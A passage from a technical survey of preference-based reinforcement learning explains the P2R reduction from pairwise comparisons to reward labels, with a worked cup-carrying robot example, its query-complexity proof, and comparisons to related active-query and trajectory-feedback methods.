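Using a fixed reference avoids the problem of a changing opponent, which Doubler handled by dividing time into epochs. Inverting the link function corrects for its curvature, so the same difference in utility produces about the same difference in labels whatever the reference is.

P2R also inverts the link for each trajectory separately, before any averaging over trajectories. This resolves the earlier example with arms P and Q, where a bandit algorithm that used wins as rewards settled on P although Q has the higher mean. If the reference is the opponent that always gives 0, P2R labels Q's outcomes as roughly 10 and 0. The reward-based algorithm averages these labels to about 1.1, compared with 1 for P, and correctly prefers Q.

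The limits on $x$ in step 6 matter when $\tau$ wins or loses every comparison. The logistic function never reaches 1, so a win share of exactly 1 has no finite inverse, and P2R returns $H$, the largest possible difference. The limit $\beta$ in step 7 allows for small errors in the labels. If the candidates had to match every label exactly, P2R would soon discard the true utility along with the wrong ones.

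The record in step 3 keeps the labels consistent. Without it, the same trajectory could receive one label early on and another after the confidence set has shrunk. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm robust if it still succeeds when a small error $\varepsilon(\tau)$ shifts the reward of each trajectory, and storing the labels ensures that, within a run, the error depends only on $\tau$. The labels still depend on the order in which trajectories arrive, so strictly speaking the reward-based algorithm has to tolerate errors determined during the run, which is harder than tolerating errors fixed in advance.

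The same procedure works for comparisons of single steps, where $\tau$ is one state-action pair and the reference is another. The algorithm then gets a reward at every step, while comparisons of whole trajectories require an algorithm that can learn from one reward per episode.

### A run with five trajectories

Suppose the cup-carrying robot makes two trips per episode over a floor that is always dry. On each trip it chooses a route and then a speed, so $H = 4$. The person values each short route at $w_1$, each fast walk at $w_2$, and long routes and slow walks at 0, so an episode with $S$ short routes and $F$ fast walks has utility $w_1 S + w_2 F$. The true weights are $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, but P2R starts with only the information that both lie between 0 and 1.

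The random policy takes the long route twice, once quickly and once slowly, so the reference has $S = 0$ and $F = 1$. Let $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, so P2R requests comparisons when the candidates differ by 0.2 or more. Let $\beta = \varepsilon_0^2/4 = 0.0025$, as in the proof. The link function is logistic, and each question consists of 100,000 comparisons, so the labels are accurate to about 0.01.

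| Trajectory | $S$ | $F$ | Relative reward | Largest difference between candidates | Comparisons? | Label | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ | 1 | 1 | $w_1$ | 1.00 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| $\tau_2$ | 1 | 1 | $w_1$ | 0.10 | No | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| $\tau_3$ | 1 | 2 | $w_1 + w_2$ | 1.10 | Yes | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| $\tau_4$ | 0 | 2 | $w_2$ | 0.14 | No | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| $\tau_5$ | 2 | 0 | $2w_1 - w_2$ | 0.32 | Yes | 1.29 | 1.30 |

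The first trajectory has one more short route than the reference and the same number of fast walks, so its relative reward is $w_1$. This could be anything from 0 to 1, so P2R requests comparisons. The first trajectory wins 68.8 percent of them, and applying the inverse of the logistic function to this win rate gives an estimate of $\ln(0.688/0.312) \approx 0.79$ for $w_1$. P2R then keeps only the candidates that satisfy $(w_1 - 0.79)^2 \le 0.0025$, which puts $w_1$ between 0.74 and 0.84.

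In $\tau_2$ the robot makes the same two trips in the opposite order. The candidates now differ by at most 0.10, so P2R uses the value from one of them, here 0.76. The third trajectory adds a fast walk. Nothing has narrowed down $w_2$ yet, so the candidates differ by 1.10 and P2R requests a second round of comparisons.

The person has never compared the fourth trajectory with anything, but the class of candidates makes its relative reward, $w_2$, equal to the difference between those of $\tau_3$ and $\tau_1$. The earlier answers therefore restrict $w_2$ to between 0.25 and 0.39, which is narrow enough.

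The relative reward of $\tau_5$ also follows from the earlier ones, since $2w_1 - w_2$ is three times the first, minus the third. But multiplying by three triples the uncertainty about the first, and the candidates differ by 0.32. P2R therefore needs a third round of comparisons even though only two weights are unknown. This is why the eluder dimension of a linear class exceeds its number of weights by a logarithmic factor.

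After these three rounds, the person doesn't need to make any more comparisons. Only nine combinations of $S$ and $F$ exist, and the remaining candidates differ by at most 0.13 on any of them, so P2R can label any number of further episodes.

The order of the trajectories affects the number of questions. If the robot had started with two short slow trips and then two short fast ones, those two questions would have been enough to determine every reward to within 0.10. P2R cannot choose the order, because it has to take the trajectories as the algorithm produces them.

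### The guarantee

Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues covers any reward-based algorithm that still finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy when every reward may be wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, this tolerance is typically of order $\varepsilon/H$. Suppose the algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after $C(\varepsilon, \delta)$ episodes. Suppose also that the true utility belongs to $\mathcal{R}$ and that the link is known and has slope at least $\alpha$ between $-H$ and $H$. With P2R supplying the rewards, the algorithm then finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, using $C(\varepsilon, \delta)$ episodes and

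$$\widetilde{O}\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

comparisons, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Learning takes the same number of episodes as it would with visible rewards. For a fixed $g$ and class of rewards, the bound on the number of comparisons does not depend on how many episodes learning takes.

| Method | Episodes | What the person judges | Waits for answers |
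|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | As with visible rewards | Every trajectory | One per episode |
| Learn the reward first | Extra exploration before a reward is available | A set of pairs chosen in advance | One |
| P2R | As with visible rewards | At most $d$ trajectories, $m$ times each | At most $d$ |

The $m$ comparisons for a trajectory do not depend on each other, so people can make them in parallel, and training pauses at most $d$ times. The model also assumes that repeated answers are independent. A person who sees the same pair twice will probably give the same answer, so in practice the repeated answers would have to come from different people who share a utility.

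Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, at scale $\varepsilon_0$, of a class slightly larger than $\mathcal{R}$. P2R learns relative rewards $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$, and the candidates may assign different utilities to $\tau_0$. Wang and colleagues therefore add a free constant to each candidate, which gives the class

$$\overline{\mathcal{R}} = \{r + c : r \in \mathcal{R},\ -H \le c \le 0\}.$$

For linear rewards, the constant adds only one weight, so it hardly changes the dimension. In the robot example, it adds no unknown because the two weights already determine the reference's utility.

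For other classes, the constant may increase the dimension much more. Wang and colleagues can show only that the new dimension is at most of order $H/\varepsilon_0$ times the 1.5 power of the old dimension, taken at scale $\varepsilon_0/2$. Their proof divides the possible values of $c$ into short intervals and finds one that contains the constants of many functions in a long eluder sequence. These constants are nearly equal, so the sequence would also be hard to predict without them. In the worst case, this bound multiplies the number of comparisons by a further factor of order $1/g(\varepsilon)^2$.

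The eluder dimension can also be enormous without the added constant. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a single ReLU neuron, a neural network unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its eluder dimension is exponential, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for rewards that a neural network represents. But the guarantee is an upper bound, and P2R may need far fewer queries on the trajectories it encounters.

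Large classes also make step 4 hard to compute, because P2R has to search all remaining candidates for the two that differ most. This search is easy for linear rewards, where the remaining weights form a convex set, but nobody can search all the plausible settings of a large neural network exactly. Richer kinds of answers can make even the fitting difficult. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends this line of theory to comparisons with four possible outcomes and shows that the likelihood is then unavoidably non-convex, so a fitting procedure can get stuck at a local optimum.

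### The proof in four steps

The proof sets $\varepsilon_0 = g(\varepsilon)/2$ and $\beta = \varepsilon_0^2/4$. It then shows that every label is within $2\varepsilon_0 = g(\varepsilon)$ of the true relative reward and that P2R requests comparisons for at most $d$ trajectories.

**Enough answers give an accurate label.** Let $x^* = r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau_0)$ be the true relative reward. Each comparison is a coin toss that $\tau$ wins with probability $\sigma(x^*)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent tosses strays from its mean, the observed share $\bar o$ lies within

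$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}}$$

of $\sigma(x^*)$ with probability at least $1 - \delta'$. P2R picks the $\hat r$ whose winning probability is closest to $\bar o$, so $\sigma(\hat r)$ is also within $t$ of $\bar o$. The two probabilities $\sigma(\hat r)$ and $\sigma(x^*)$ therefore differ by at most $2t$. Because the link rises by at least $\alpha$ per unit of utility, the utilities differ by at most $2t/\alpha$.

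The later steps need an error of at most $\varepsilon_0/(4\sqrt d)$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{64\, d \ln(2/\delta')}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon_0^2}.$$

**At most $d$ trajectories trigger comparisons.** Let $\tau_i$ be the $i$-th such trajectory. Two remaining candidates differ on $\tau_i$ by at least $2\varepsilon_0$, so one of them, $r_i$, differs from the true relative reward by at least $\varepsilon_0$.

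However, $r_i$ is close to the truth on the earlier trajectories. It is still in the confidence set, so the sum of its squared distances from the labels is at most $\beta$, and its Euclidean distance from them is at most $\varepsilon_0/2$. Each label is within $\varepsilon_0/(4\sqrt d)$ of the truth, and there are at most $2d$ trajectories, so the Euclidean distance between the labels and the truth is at most $\sqrt{2d} \cdot \varepsilon_0/(4\sqrt d) \approx 0.35\,\varepsilon_0$. By the triangle inequality, the Euclidean distance between $r_i$ and the truth is at most about $0.85\,\varepsilon_0$.

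So $\tilde r_i$ and $\tilde r^*$ nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but differ by at least $\varepsilon_0$ on $\tau_i$. This is the condition for $\tau_i$ to be $\varepsilon_0$-independent of its predecessors (Wang and colleagues define independence with "at least $\varepsilon$" rather than "more than $\varepsilon$"). The trajectories that trigger comparisons therefore form a sequence of the kind whose length the eluder dimension measures, and no such sequence in $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ is longer than $d$.

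The limit of $2d$ avoids a circular argument. The labels must all be accurate at once, and the proof can ensure this only for a number of labels known in advance, so it does so for the first $2d$. If more than $d$ trajectories triggered comparisons, the first $d + 1$ would already make the sequence too long.

**The true utility stays in the confidence set.** There are at most $d$ labels from comparisons, each with an error of at most $\varepsilon_0/(4\sqrt d)$. The squared errors of the true utility therefore add up to at most

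$$d \cdot \frac{\varepsilon_0^2}{16 d} = \frac{\varepsilon_0^2}{16},$$

which is less than $\beta$, so P2R never removes $r^*$.

Every label is close to the true relative reward. The first step bounds the error of labels that come from comparisons. When a label comes from a candidate in the confidence set instead, all candidates in the set differ by less than $2\varepsilon_0$ on that trajectory. The true utility is in the set, so the label is within $2\varepsilon_0$ of the true relative reward.

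The reward-based algorithm therefore never sees an error larger than $g(\varepsilon)$. Each of at most $d$ trajectories costs $m$ comparisons, so the total is at most

$$d \cdot m = \frac{256\, d^2 \ln(2/\delta')}{\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2}.$$

One factor of $d$ comes from the number of trajectories and the other from the accuracy each label needs, because small errors add up in the sum that defines the confidence set. The number of episodes has no effect because only the labels from comparisons are subject to chance. If those are accurate, all the other labels must be too, however many the algorithm requests.

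The formula's constants are very large. In the robot example, $d$ is at most 9 because there are only nine distinct inputs. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the slope of the logistic function at a difference of 4, the formula gives $m$ as about 1.2 billion, compared with the 100,000 in the table.

### Why a missing constant does no harm

P2R estimates $r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau_0)$, so its labels differ from the true utilities by the unknown constant $r^*(\tau_0)$. When each label applies to a whole episode, this constant shifts every policy's value equally, so a policy that is $\varepsilon$-optimal for the relative reward is also $\varepsilon$-optimal for the true one.

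With comparisons of single steps, the shift occurs at every step. If every episode has exactly $H$ steps, the total shift is $H$ times the reward of the reference pair, which is again the same for every policy. In the original two-step robot example, suppose the reference pair is going fast on a dry floor, which has reward 1. The best policy's value falls from 1.8 to $-0.2$, and the value of the policy that always goes fast on the short route falls from 1.6 to $-0.4$, so the difference between them is still 0.2.

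The argument would fail if episodes could end early. Suppose the robot has taken the short route, found the floor wet, and may now stop. Stopping gives a true total of 1, while continuing slowly gives 1.5. With the shifted rewards, the short route counts as 0 and the slow walk as $-0.5$, so stopping looks better. Padding short episodes with idle steps worth 0 would fix this, as long as the idle steps received the same shift as the others.

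### Earlier methods that choose what to ask

Long before P2R, researchers had worked on learners that decide when to request feedback. The closest in form is the KWIK framework ("knows what it knows"), which *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) applies to linear models. For each input, a KWIK learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a polynomial bound. P2R uses its agreement test to make the same choice for rewards. But in the KWIK work the unknown was often how the environment responds, and an "I don't know" could send the agent to explore that area. P2R instead resolves the uncertainty immediately by requesting comparisons.

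In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent decides at each step whether to pay to observe the reward. For example, the reward might be a patient's outcome, which takes an expensive medical test to measure. P2R hides this decision from the reward-based algorithm, which always receives a number but gets no information about whether a person was involved.

This separation makes P2R easy to combine with existing algorithms, but it also means that P2R may request comparisons that do not help find the best policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food and can ask a person how much they like each item. Only two of its possible routes could be optimal. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. P2R does not take into account which policies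 could still be optimal, so if its candidate reward functions disagreed about a trajectory with the pear, it would request comparisons even if they all gave that trajectory a low reward.

Kong and Yang came closest to P2R's theory, in work presented in 2022. Their learner first explores without rewards and collects a pool of state-action pairs. It then repeatedly picks the pair on which two candidate functions can differ most while nearly agreeing on the pairs already picked:

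$$b_k(z) = \sup_{\|f - f'\|_{\mathcal{Z}_{k-1}} \le \beta} |f(z) - f'(z)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}_{k-1}$ is the set of pairs picked so far, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences on that set. In the example with two trips, a rule like this would start with the two trajectories that settle everything. The rule does not use the person's answers, so the learner can pick all its questions first and ask them together.

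The person in this method rates single actions as good or bad instead of comparing them. Kong and Yang assume that the probability of a "good" rating always differs from one half by more than some margin $\Delta$. For a teacher who is right at least 80 percent of the time, $\Delta$ is about 0.3. The method then needs on the order of $H \dim^2$ answers regardless of $\varepsilon$, where $\dim$ is a complexity measure that includes the eluder dimension. Since a reward can be only 0 or 1, the learner can round its estimates and recover the reward exactly on most of the pool. P2R has to estimate real-valued utilities to within $g(\varepsilon)$, so it needs more comparisons as the target gets stricter, but it needs no separate exploration phase.

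Wang and colleagues probably did not borrow P2R's query rule from Kong and Yang or the KWIK papers, since they cite neither. They cite Ailon and colleagues for the idea of reducing preferences to rewards in bandits, and Russo and Van Roy for the eluder dimension. Kong and Yang took the eluder dimension from the same source, which may explain why both methods query where the remaining candidates differ most or differ too much.

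*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) dates from about the same time as P2R and addresses a similar problem with comparisons. In it, a robot has to move a cup to a place that only the person knows. The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible goals and estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its later actions, which it uses to decide when to ask and what to ask. P2R instead keeps a confidence set of reward functions without assigning them probabilities. This makes the worst-case proof simpler but ignores how plausible each candidate is.

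Later methods still ask for comparisons only when uncertain, but they are no longer strictly separate from the learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) requests a comparison of two answers only if their features differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have covered poorly. Otherwise it leaves the policy unchanged, whereas P2R would still return a label. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects batches of trajectory pairs and uses experimental design to select the most informative ones, which avoids P2R's dependence on the order in which pairs arrive. In the paper's experiments, the method needed few comparisons and was competitive with learning from visible rewards.

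Practical systems often alternate between fitting a reward model to the answers collected so far and improving the policy with that model. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) follows this pattern. A pretrained vision-language model supplies preference labels, and the oracle corrects a limited number of the noisy ones. Like P2R, the method saves human effort by answering some requests automatically, but it uses the pretrained model's labels instead of relying on agreement among all the reward functions that still fit the data.

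## Which reward-based algorithms can run on the estimated rewards?

P2R can supply the rewards for a reward-based algorithm only if the algorithm still finds a good policy when every reward label is slightly wrong. The algorithm must also be able to learn from the kind of label that the comparisons produce.

### Tolerance for small errors

Wang and colleagues call an algorithm $g(\varepsilon)$-robust if it tolerates label errors of up to $g(\varepsilon)$, as P2R's guarantee requires, without needing more episodes. These errors may not average out, and could all make a bad policy look good.

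In tabular problems, where the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each of finitely many states and actions, this kind of robustness requires almost nothing extra. Suppose every step's label is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(4H)$. The wrong labels are the rewards of another tabular problem with the same transitions, so the algorithm's guarantee applies to that problem too. With $C(\varepsilon/2, \delta)$ episodes, it finds a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best for the wrong labels.

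An episode has $H$ steps, so the errors change the value of any policy by at most $H \cdot \varepsilon/(4H) = \varepsilon/4$. Write $V'$ for values under the wrong labels. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \Big(V'(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big) - \Big(V'(\hat\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The only drawback is the stricter target of $\varepsilon/2$. If the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, halving the target quadruples it, so P2R keeps the number of episodes the same only up to a constant factor.

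For the two-step cup-carrying robot and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the proof allows an error of 0.025 per label, but in this problem the labels can be less accurate. If every label is wrong by 0.1 in the direction that most favours the long route, the best policy's apparent value falls from 1.8 to 1.72 and that of the long route at speed rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so the best policy still has the higher apparent value.

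The proof does not apply to algorithms that fit a function to the rewards, because the estimated rewards may not belong to the class of functions being fitted. A linear reward plus small arbitrary errors may no longer be linear, and the fit can magnify the errors on trajectories that differ from those already seen. Wang and colleagues report that many algorithms with linear function approximation still tolerate errors of $\varepsilon$ divided by a polynomial in $H$ and the number of features.

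### A conversion for any algorithm

Wang and colleagues also give a way to make any algorithm robust without changing its internals. It replaces each label $r$, which lies between $-H$ and $H$, with the result of a coin toss:

$$b(r) = \begin{cases} +2H & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{r}{4H}, \\ -2H & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{r}{4H}. \end{cases}$$

The average of $b(r)$ is exactly $r$, so an algorithm that can handle random rewards of this size can still learn from it. Small errors in $r$, however, rarely change $b(r)$. Suppose $H = 10$, the algorithm runs for 10,000 episodes, and each label is wrong by at most 0.0001. Each error changes the probability of heads by at most 0.0000025. Over the whole run, the errors would change at most 0.025 tosses on average, so most likely they would change none.

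The proof bounds how much the errors can change the probability of any sequence of tosses. Both sides of the coin have probability at least $1/4$, so an error of size $\eta$ changes the probability of either side by a factor of at most $1 + \eta/H$. Over $K$ episodes these factors multiply to at most

$$\Big(1 + \frac{\eta}{H}\Big)^K \le e^{K\eta/H},$$

which is below 3 if $\eta \le 1/K$. The errors can therefore make failure at most three times as likely. Running the original algorithm with failure probability $\delta/3$ compensates for this.

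The converted algorithm tolerates errors of only $1/C$, where $C$ is its number of episodes. P2R's bound on comparisons is $d^2/(\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2)$ up to logarithmic factors, so with $g = 1/C$ it becomes $d^2 C^2/\alpha^2$. P2R loses its main advantage because this bound grows with the square of the number of episodes.

The difference is large even for the two-step robot, which has three states and two actions. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a good tabular algorithm needs on the order of $H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2 = 4{,}800$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the conversion, its tolerance is $g = \varepsilon/(4H) = 0.0125$, which multiplies the number of comparisons by $1/g^2 = 6{,}400$. With the conversion, the tolerance is $1/4{,}800$ and the factor is about 23 million. The claim that the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of episodes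 therefore holds only for an algorithm that is robust without the conversion.

### Worst-case and average error

Robustness limits the largest error over all trajectories, whereas developers usually check a reward model's average accuracy on comparisons held out from training. A model might be exactly right on 999 trajectories in 1,000 and rate the last one 5 points too high. Its average error is only 0.005, but a learner that searches for high rewards will tend to settle on the overrated trajectory. A small average error is therefore not enough to satisfy the condition in P2R's guarantee.

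A fitted model can also keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, no number of episodes is enough for a learner that fits a single reward model to its past episodes and then explores using that model. For example, two reward functions might fit all the data so far and disagree only about the long route. If the learner picks the one in which the long route is worthless, it never takes that route and never finds out that the model is wrong.

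P2R avoids both problems, since it checks every trajectory that the algorithm runs and leaves exploration to the algorithm.

### One label per episode

A robust standard algorithm can use P2R's labels directly if the person compares single steps, but comparisons of whole trajectories yield only one number per episode. The simplest workaround is to assign this number to the last step and a reward of 0 to all earlier steps, but this can lead a standard algorithm to wrong results.

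In the two-step robot problem, going fast on a dry floor would then earn 2 after the short route and 1.5 after the long one. A standard algorithm keeps a single estimate for this state and action, which is 1.75 if the two cases occur equally often. Under this estimate, the long route, which always leads to a dry floor, is worth 1.75, and the short route is worth $0.6 \times 1.75 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.65$. The algorithm therefore chooses the long route, although its true value is 1.5 and the short route's is 1.8.

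When the utility is a sum of step rewards, the learner can instead work out the step rewards from the totals, because each episode gives one linear equation. For example, if the short route followed by a fast walk on a dry floor totals 2, and the long route followed by the same walk totals 1.5, then the short route is worth 0.5 more. The totals cannot show whether a constant belongs to the routes or to the ways of walking, but this does not matter because every episode contains one of each. According to Chen and colleagues, most research on this kind of feedback, including that of Efroni, Merlis and Mannor in 2021, has assumed linear rewards.

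In 2021, Chatterji, Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan studied feedback that arrives once per episode. Kausik and colleagues describe the utility in Chatterji et al.'s model as linear in features of the whole trajectory. The best policy may then depend on the history, but standard algorithms look only for Markov policies.

Kausik and colleagues give an example in which every Markov policy falls short of the best policy by at least 1/4. In a version with the robot, it starts on a dry floor, and at each later step the floor is wet with probability one half, whatever the robot does. The person wants the robot to go fast until it first meets a wet patch, and slowly from then on because its wheels are wet. An episode has utility 1 if the robot follows this rule throughout, and 0 otherwise.

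A robot that remembers the wet patch always gets 1. A Markov policy can use the step number and the current floor, but not the past. Suppose the third step is on a dry floor. If the second step was also dry, the robot should go fast, and if it was wet, slowly. Each case occurs in a quarter of episodes, and the policy must treat both alike, so it fails in at least a quarter of episodes. Over $T$ episodes, its regret is at least $T/4$.

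One solution is to treat the whole history as the state. Standard algorithms then work again, but the number of states can grow to about $(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^H$, which for three states, two actions and 20 steps is more than $10^{15}$. Kausik and colleagues avoid most of this growth by using the fact that the next state still depends only on the current state and action. Their algorithm POR-UCRL learns the transitions in the ordinary way and treats only the utility as a function of the history. With one good-or-bad rating at the end of each episode, its cardinal regret is at most of order

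$$\Big(|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{H|\mathcal{A}|} + \sqrt{d_E d_C}\Big)\sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class of utilities, and $d_C$ is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely. For utilities that are linear in trajectory features, Kausik and colleagues say that this improves on the earlier bound of Chatterji and colleagues.

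The second term can still be very large. For the combination lock with $H$ digits and $A$ options each, Kausik and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets feedback only at the end has regret of order at least $\sqrt{A^H T}$. With four decimal digits this is about $100\sqrt{T}$, so the learner can make little progress in its first 10,000 or so attempts. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, a learner can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 attempts. Kausik and colleagues show that GOLF, an existing algorithm for per-step rewards, can also use the clicks. They measure how difficult each digit is once the learner has mastered the earlier ones, and this difficulty is 10 for this lock instead of at least 9,998.

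Feedback at the end of each attempt would also be enough if it gave partial credit. A learner that was told the total number of clicks only then would still know how many leading digits were correct, and would again need at most 40 attempts.

### Three algorithms that work with P2R

Wang and colleagues combine P2R with three existing algorithms. In the table, $n = |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of state-action pairs, and $L$ is the logarithm of the number of value functions (for GOLF) or transition models (for OMLE) that the algorithm considers. The reward class has eluder dimension $d_0$, or $d$ with the added free constant that P2R requires. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

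| Algorithm | What the person compares | Tolerated error | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | Single steps | $\varepsilon/H$ | $H^3 n/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2 n^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| GOLF | Single steps | $\varepsilon/(H\sqrt{d_B})$ | $d_B H^4 L/\varepsilon^2$ | $d_B d^2 H^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| OMLE | Whole trajectories | $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d_0}$ | $H^2 d_P N^2 L/\varepsilon^2 + H d_0 N/\varepsilon$ | $d_0 d^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

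UCBVI-BF is a tabular algorithm that estimates the transitions by counting, adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, and calculates the best policy from the last step backwards. It is the only one of the three that Wang and colleagues describe as computationally efficient with P2R. If the reward of each state-action pair is a separate unknown, a label for one pair gives no information about any other, so P2R saves comparisons only when the algorithm returns to a labeled pair. Both counts grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

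GOLF can handle problems with too many states to list. It starts with many candidates for the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The correct $Q(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus the average Q-value of the best action in the next state. GOLF discards candidates that violate this equation too much on the data and acts on the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward. The Bellman-eluder dimension $d_B$ measures how long candidates that fit the past data can keep violating the equation on new data. Wang and colleagues state GOLF's tolerance without proving it.

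The benefit of separating episodes from comparisons is clearer with GOLF. If the learner must consider a larger class of value functions, $L$ and the number of episodes grow, but the bound on comparisons stays the same as long as $d_B$ and $d$ do. For example, a robot might need many episodes to learn its way around a complicated building, even if its owner cares about only a few features of each trip.

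OMLE works with one label per episode. It keeps every transition model that fits the observed transitions almost as well as the best one. Wang and colleagues extend it to unknown rewards by also keeping every reward function that lies within the tolerated error of all the labels so far. In each round, OMLE finds the policy with the highest value under any remaining combination of model and reward, then runs $N$ exploration policies based on it. In many problems, $N = 1$. The policies may depend on the history, so OMLE could also solve the problem with the wet wheels.

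The algorithm tolerates label errors of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d_0}$. If every label is wrong by up to $\eta$, the errors add about $T\eta\sqrt{d_0}$ to the regret over $T$ episodes, so this tolerance keeps the average loss below $\varepsilon$. The tolerance has no factor of $1/H$ because each label covers a whole episode. Learning the reward adds only $H d_0 N/\varepsilon$ episodes, which grows more slowly than the number needed to learn the transitions, because P2R has already removed most of the noise by repeating each comparison.

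OMLE also covers problems in which the learner cannot fully observe the state, provided that its observations carry enough information. For example, the last $m$ observations and actions may determine the current state. The number of exploration policies is then $|\mathcal{A}|^m$, so the bound is useful only for small $m$.

Neither GOLF nor OMLE is practical in general. Chen and colleagues describe the optimisation problems in methods like GOLF as computationally inefficient, and OMLE has to search over all policies, models and reward functions at once.

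### When one label per episode is enough

OMLE's guarantee needs a utility with a small eluder dimension. Chen and colleagues developed an algorithm for learning from one label per episode that doesn't need this, as long as the utility is a sum of step rewards. It depends instead on coverability, which measures how widely different policies can spread over the environment. A problem has coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ if, for each step, a single distribution gives every state-action pair at least $1/C_{\text{cov}}$ times its probability of being visited under any policy. With finitely many pairs, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most their number, because the uniform distribution meets this condition.

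The algorithm chooses a value function $f$ and a reward function $R$ together, by maximising

$$\lambda f_1(s_1) - \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{BE}}(f; R) - \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RM}}(R).$$

The first term favours a high value at the initial state, which encourages exploration. The second penalises value functions that are inconsistent with $R$, and the third penalises reward functions that predict the observed totals badly. Choosing the value and reward functions together prevents a fitted reward model from ruling out the long route too early, because a reward function that makes an untried route attractive can be chosen as long as it fits the data. The learner then follows the resulting policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each $h$ from 1 to $H$.

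If the classes of value and reward functions have about $k$ parameters, this takes on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\, k H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with total rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. The classes must also contain the true functions and be able to represent one step of backward planning for every candidate. The bound is only about $H$ times the one for GOLF with a reward at every step.

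Chen and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, with the same dependence on $C_{\text{cov}}$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$. The learner compares each trajectory with one from the reference policy and fits the reward to the answers with a logistic loss. Because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, the learner subtracts the estimated value of the reference policy from the optimistic value. The method is white-box and requests a comparison for every pair of trajectories, so the number of comparisons grows with the number of episodes, unlike in P2R. The bound omits a constant that depends on the steepness of the link function.

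When the transitions are deterministic, the learner can fit a value function directly to the episode totals, without a separate reward function. The reward of each step equals $Q^*(s_h, a_h) - V^*(s_{h+1})$, where $V^*$ is the value of the best action, so these differences add up to the total for the episode. In the robot's problem, the long route always leads to a dry floor and has $Q^* = 1.5$. The dry floor has $V^* = 1$, and walking slowly on it has $Q^* = 0.5$. The sum is $(1.5 - 1) + 0.5 = 1$, the correct total for a slow trip over the long route. Chen and colleagues' simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions fits a value function in this way.

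These results require a small coverability. Chen and colleagues construct problems with only two steps and known transitions in which a learner with per-step rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is now the number of unknown weights, but a learner that receives only the total needs a number exponential in $d$. Adding rewards can hide information. In a simplified example, let $x$ be an unknown weighted sum of an action's features, and suppose the first step's reward is $x + \max(x, 0)$ and the second's is $-x$. Either reward reveals $x$, but their total is $\max(x, 0)$, which is 0 for every negative $x$. This total is the ReLU neuron from the discussion of the eluder dimension, so P2R's bound for whole-trajectory comparisons would be exponential here too. Comparing single steps would avoid the problem.

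Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners that have only a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each with a single noisy label whose average is the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, needs on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C$ measures how much more often the best policy visits any state-action pair than the recorded policy did. This is a factor of $H$ more trajectories than are needed with per-step rewards.

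Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. It holds even with deterministic transitions, two actions and good coverage, so the extra samples are needed because step rewards are missing, not because of exploration. OPAC keeps the same dependence on $H$ and $C$ when it uses comparisons instead of numerical labels, up to constants that depend on the preference model. The lower bound may not apply to P2R, which can repeat comparisons until a label has almost no noise.

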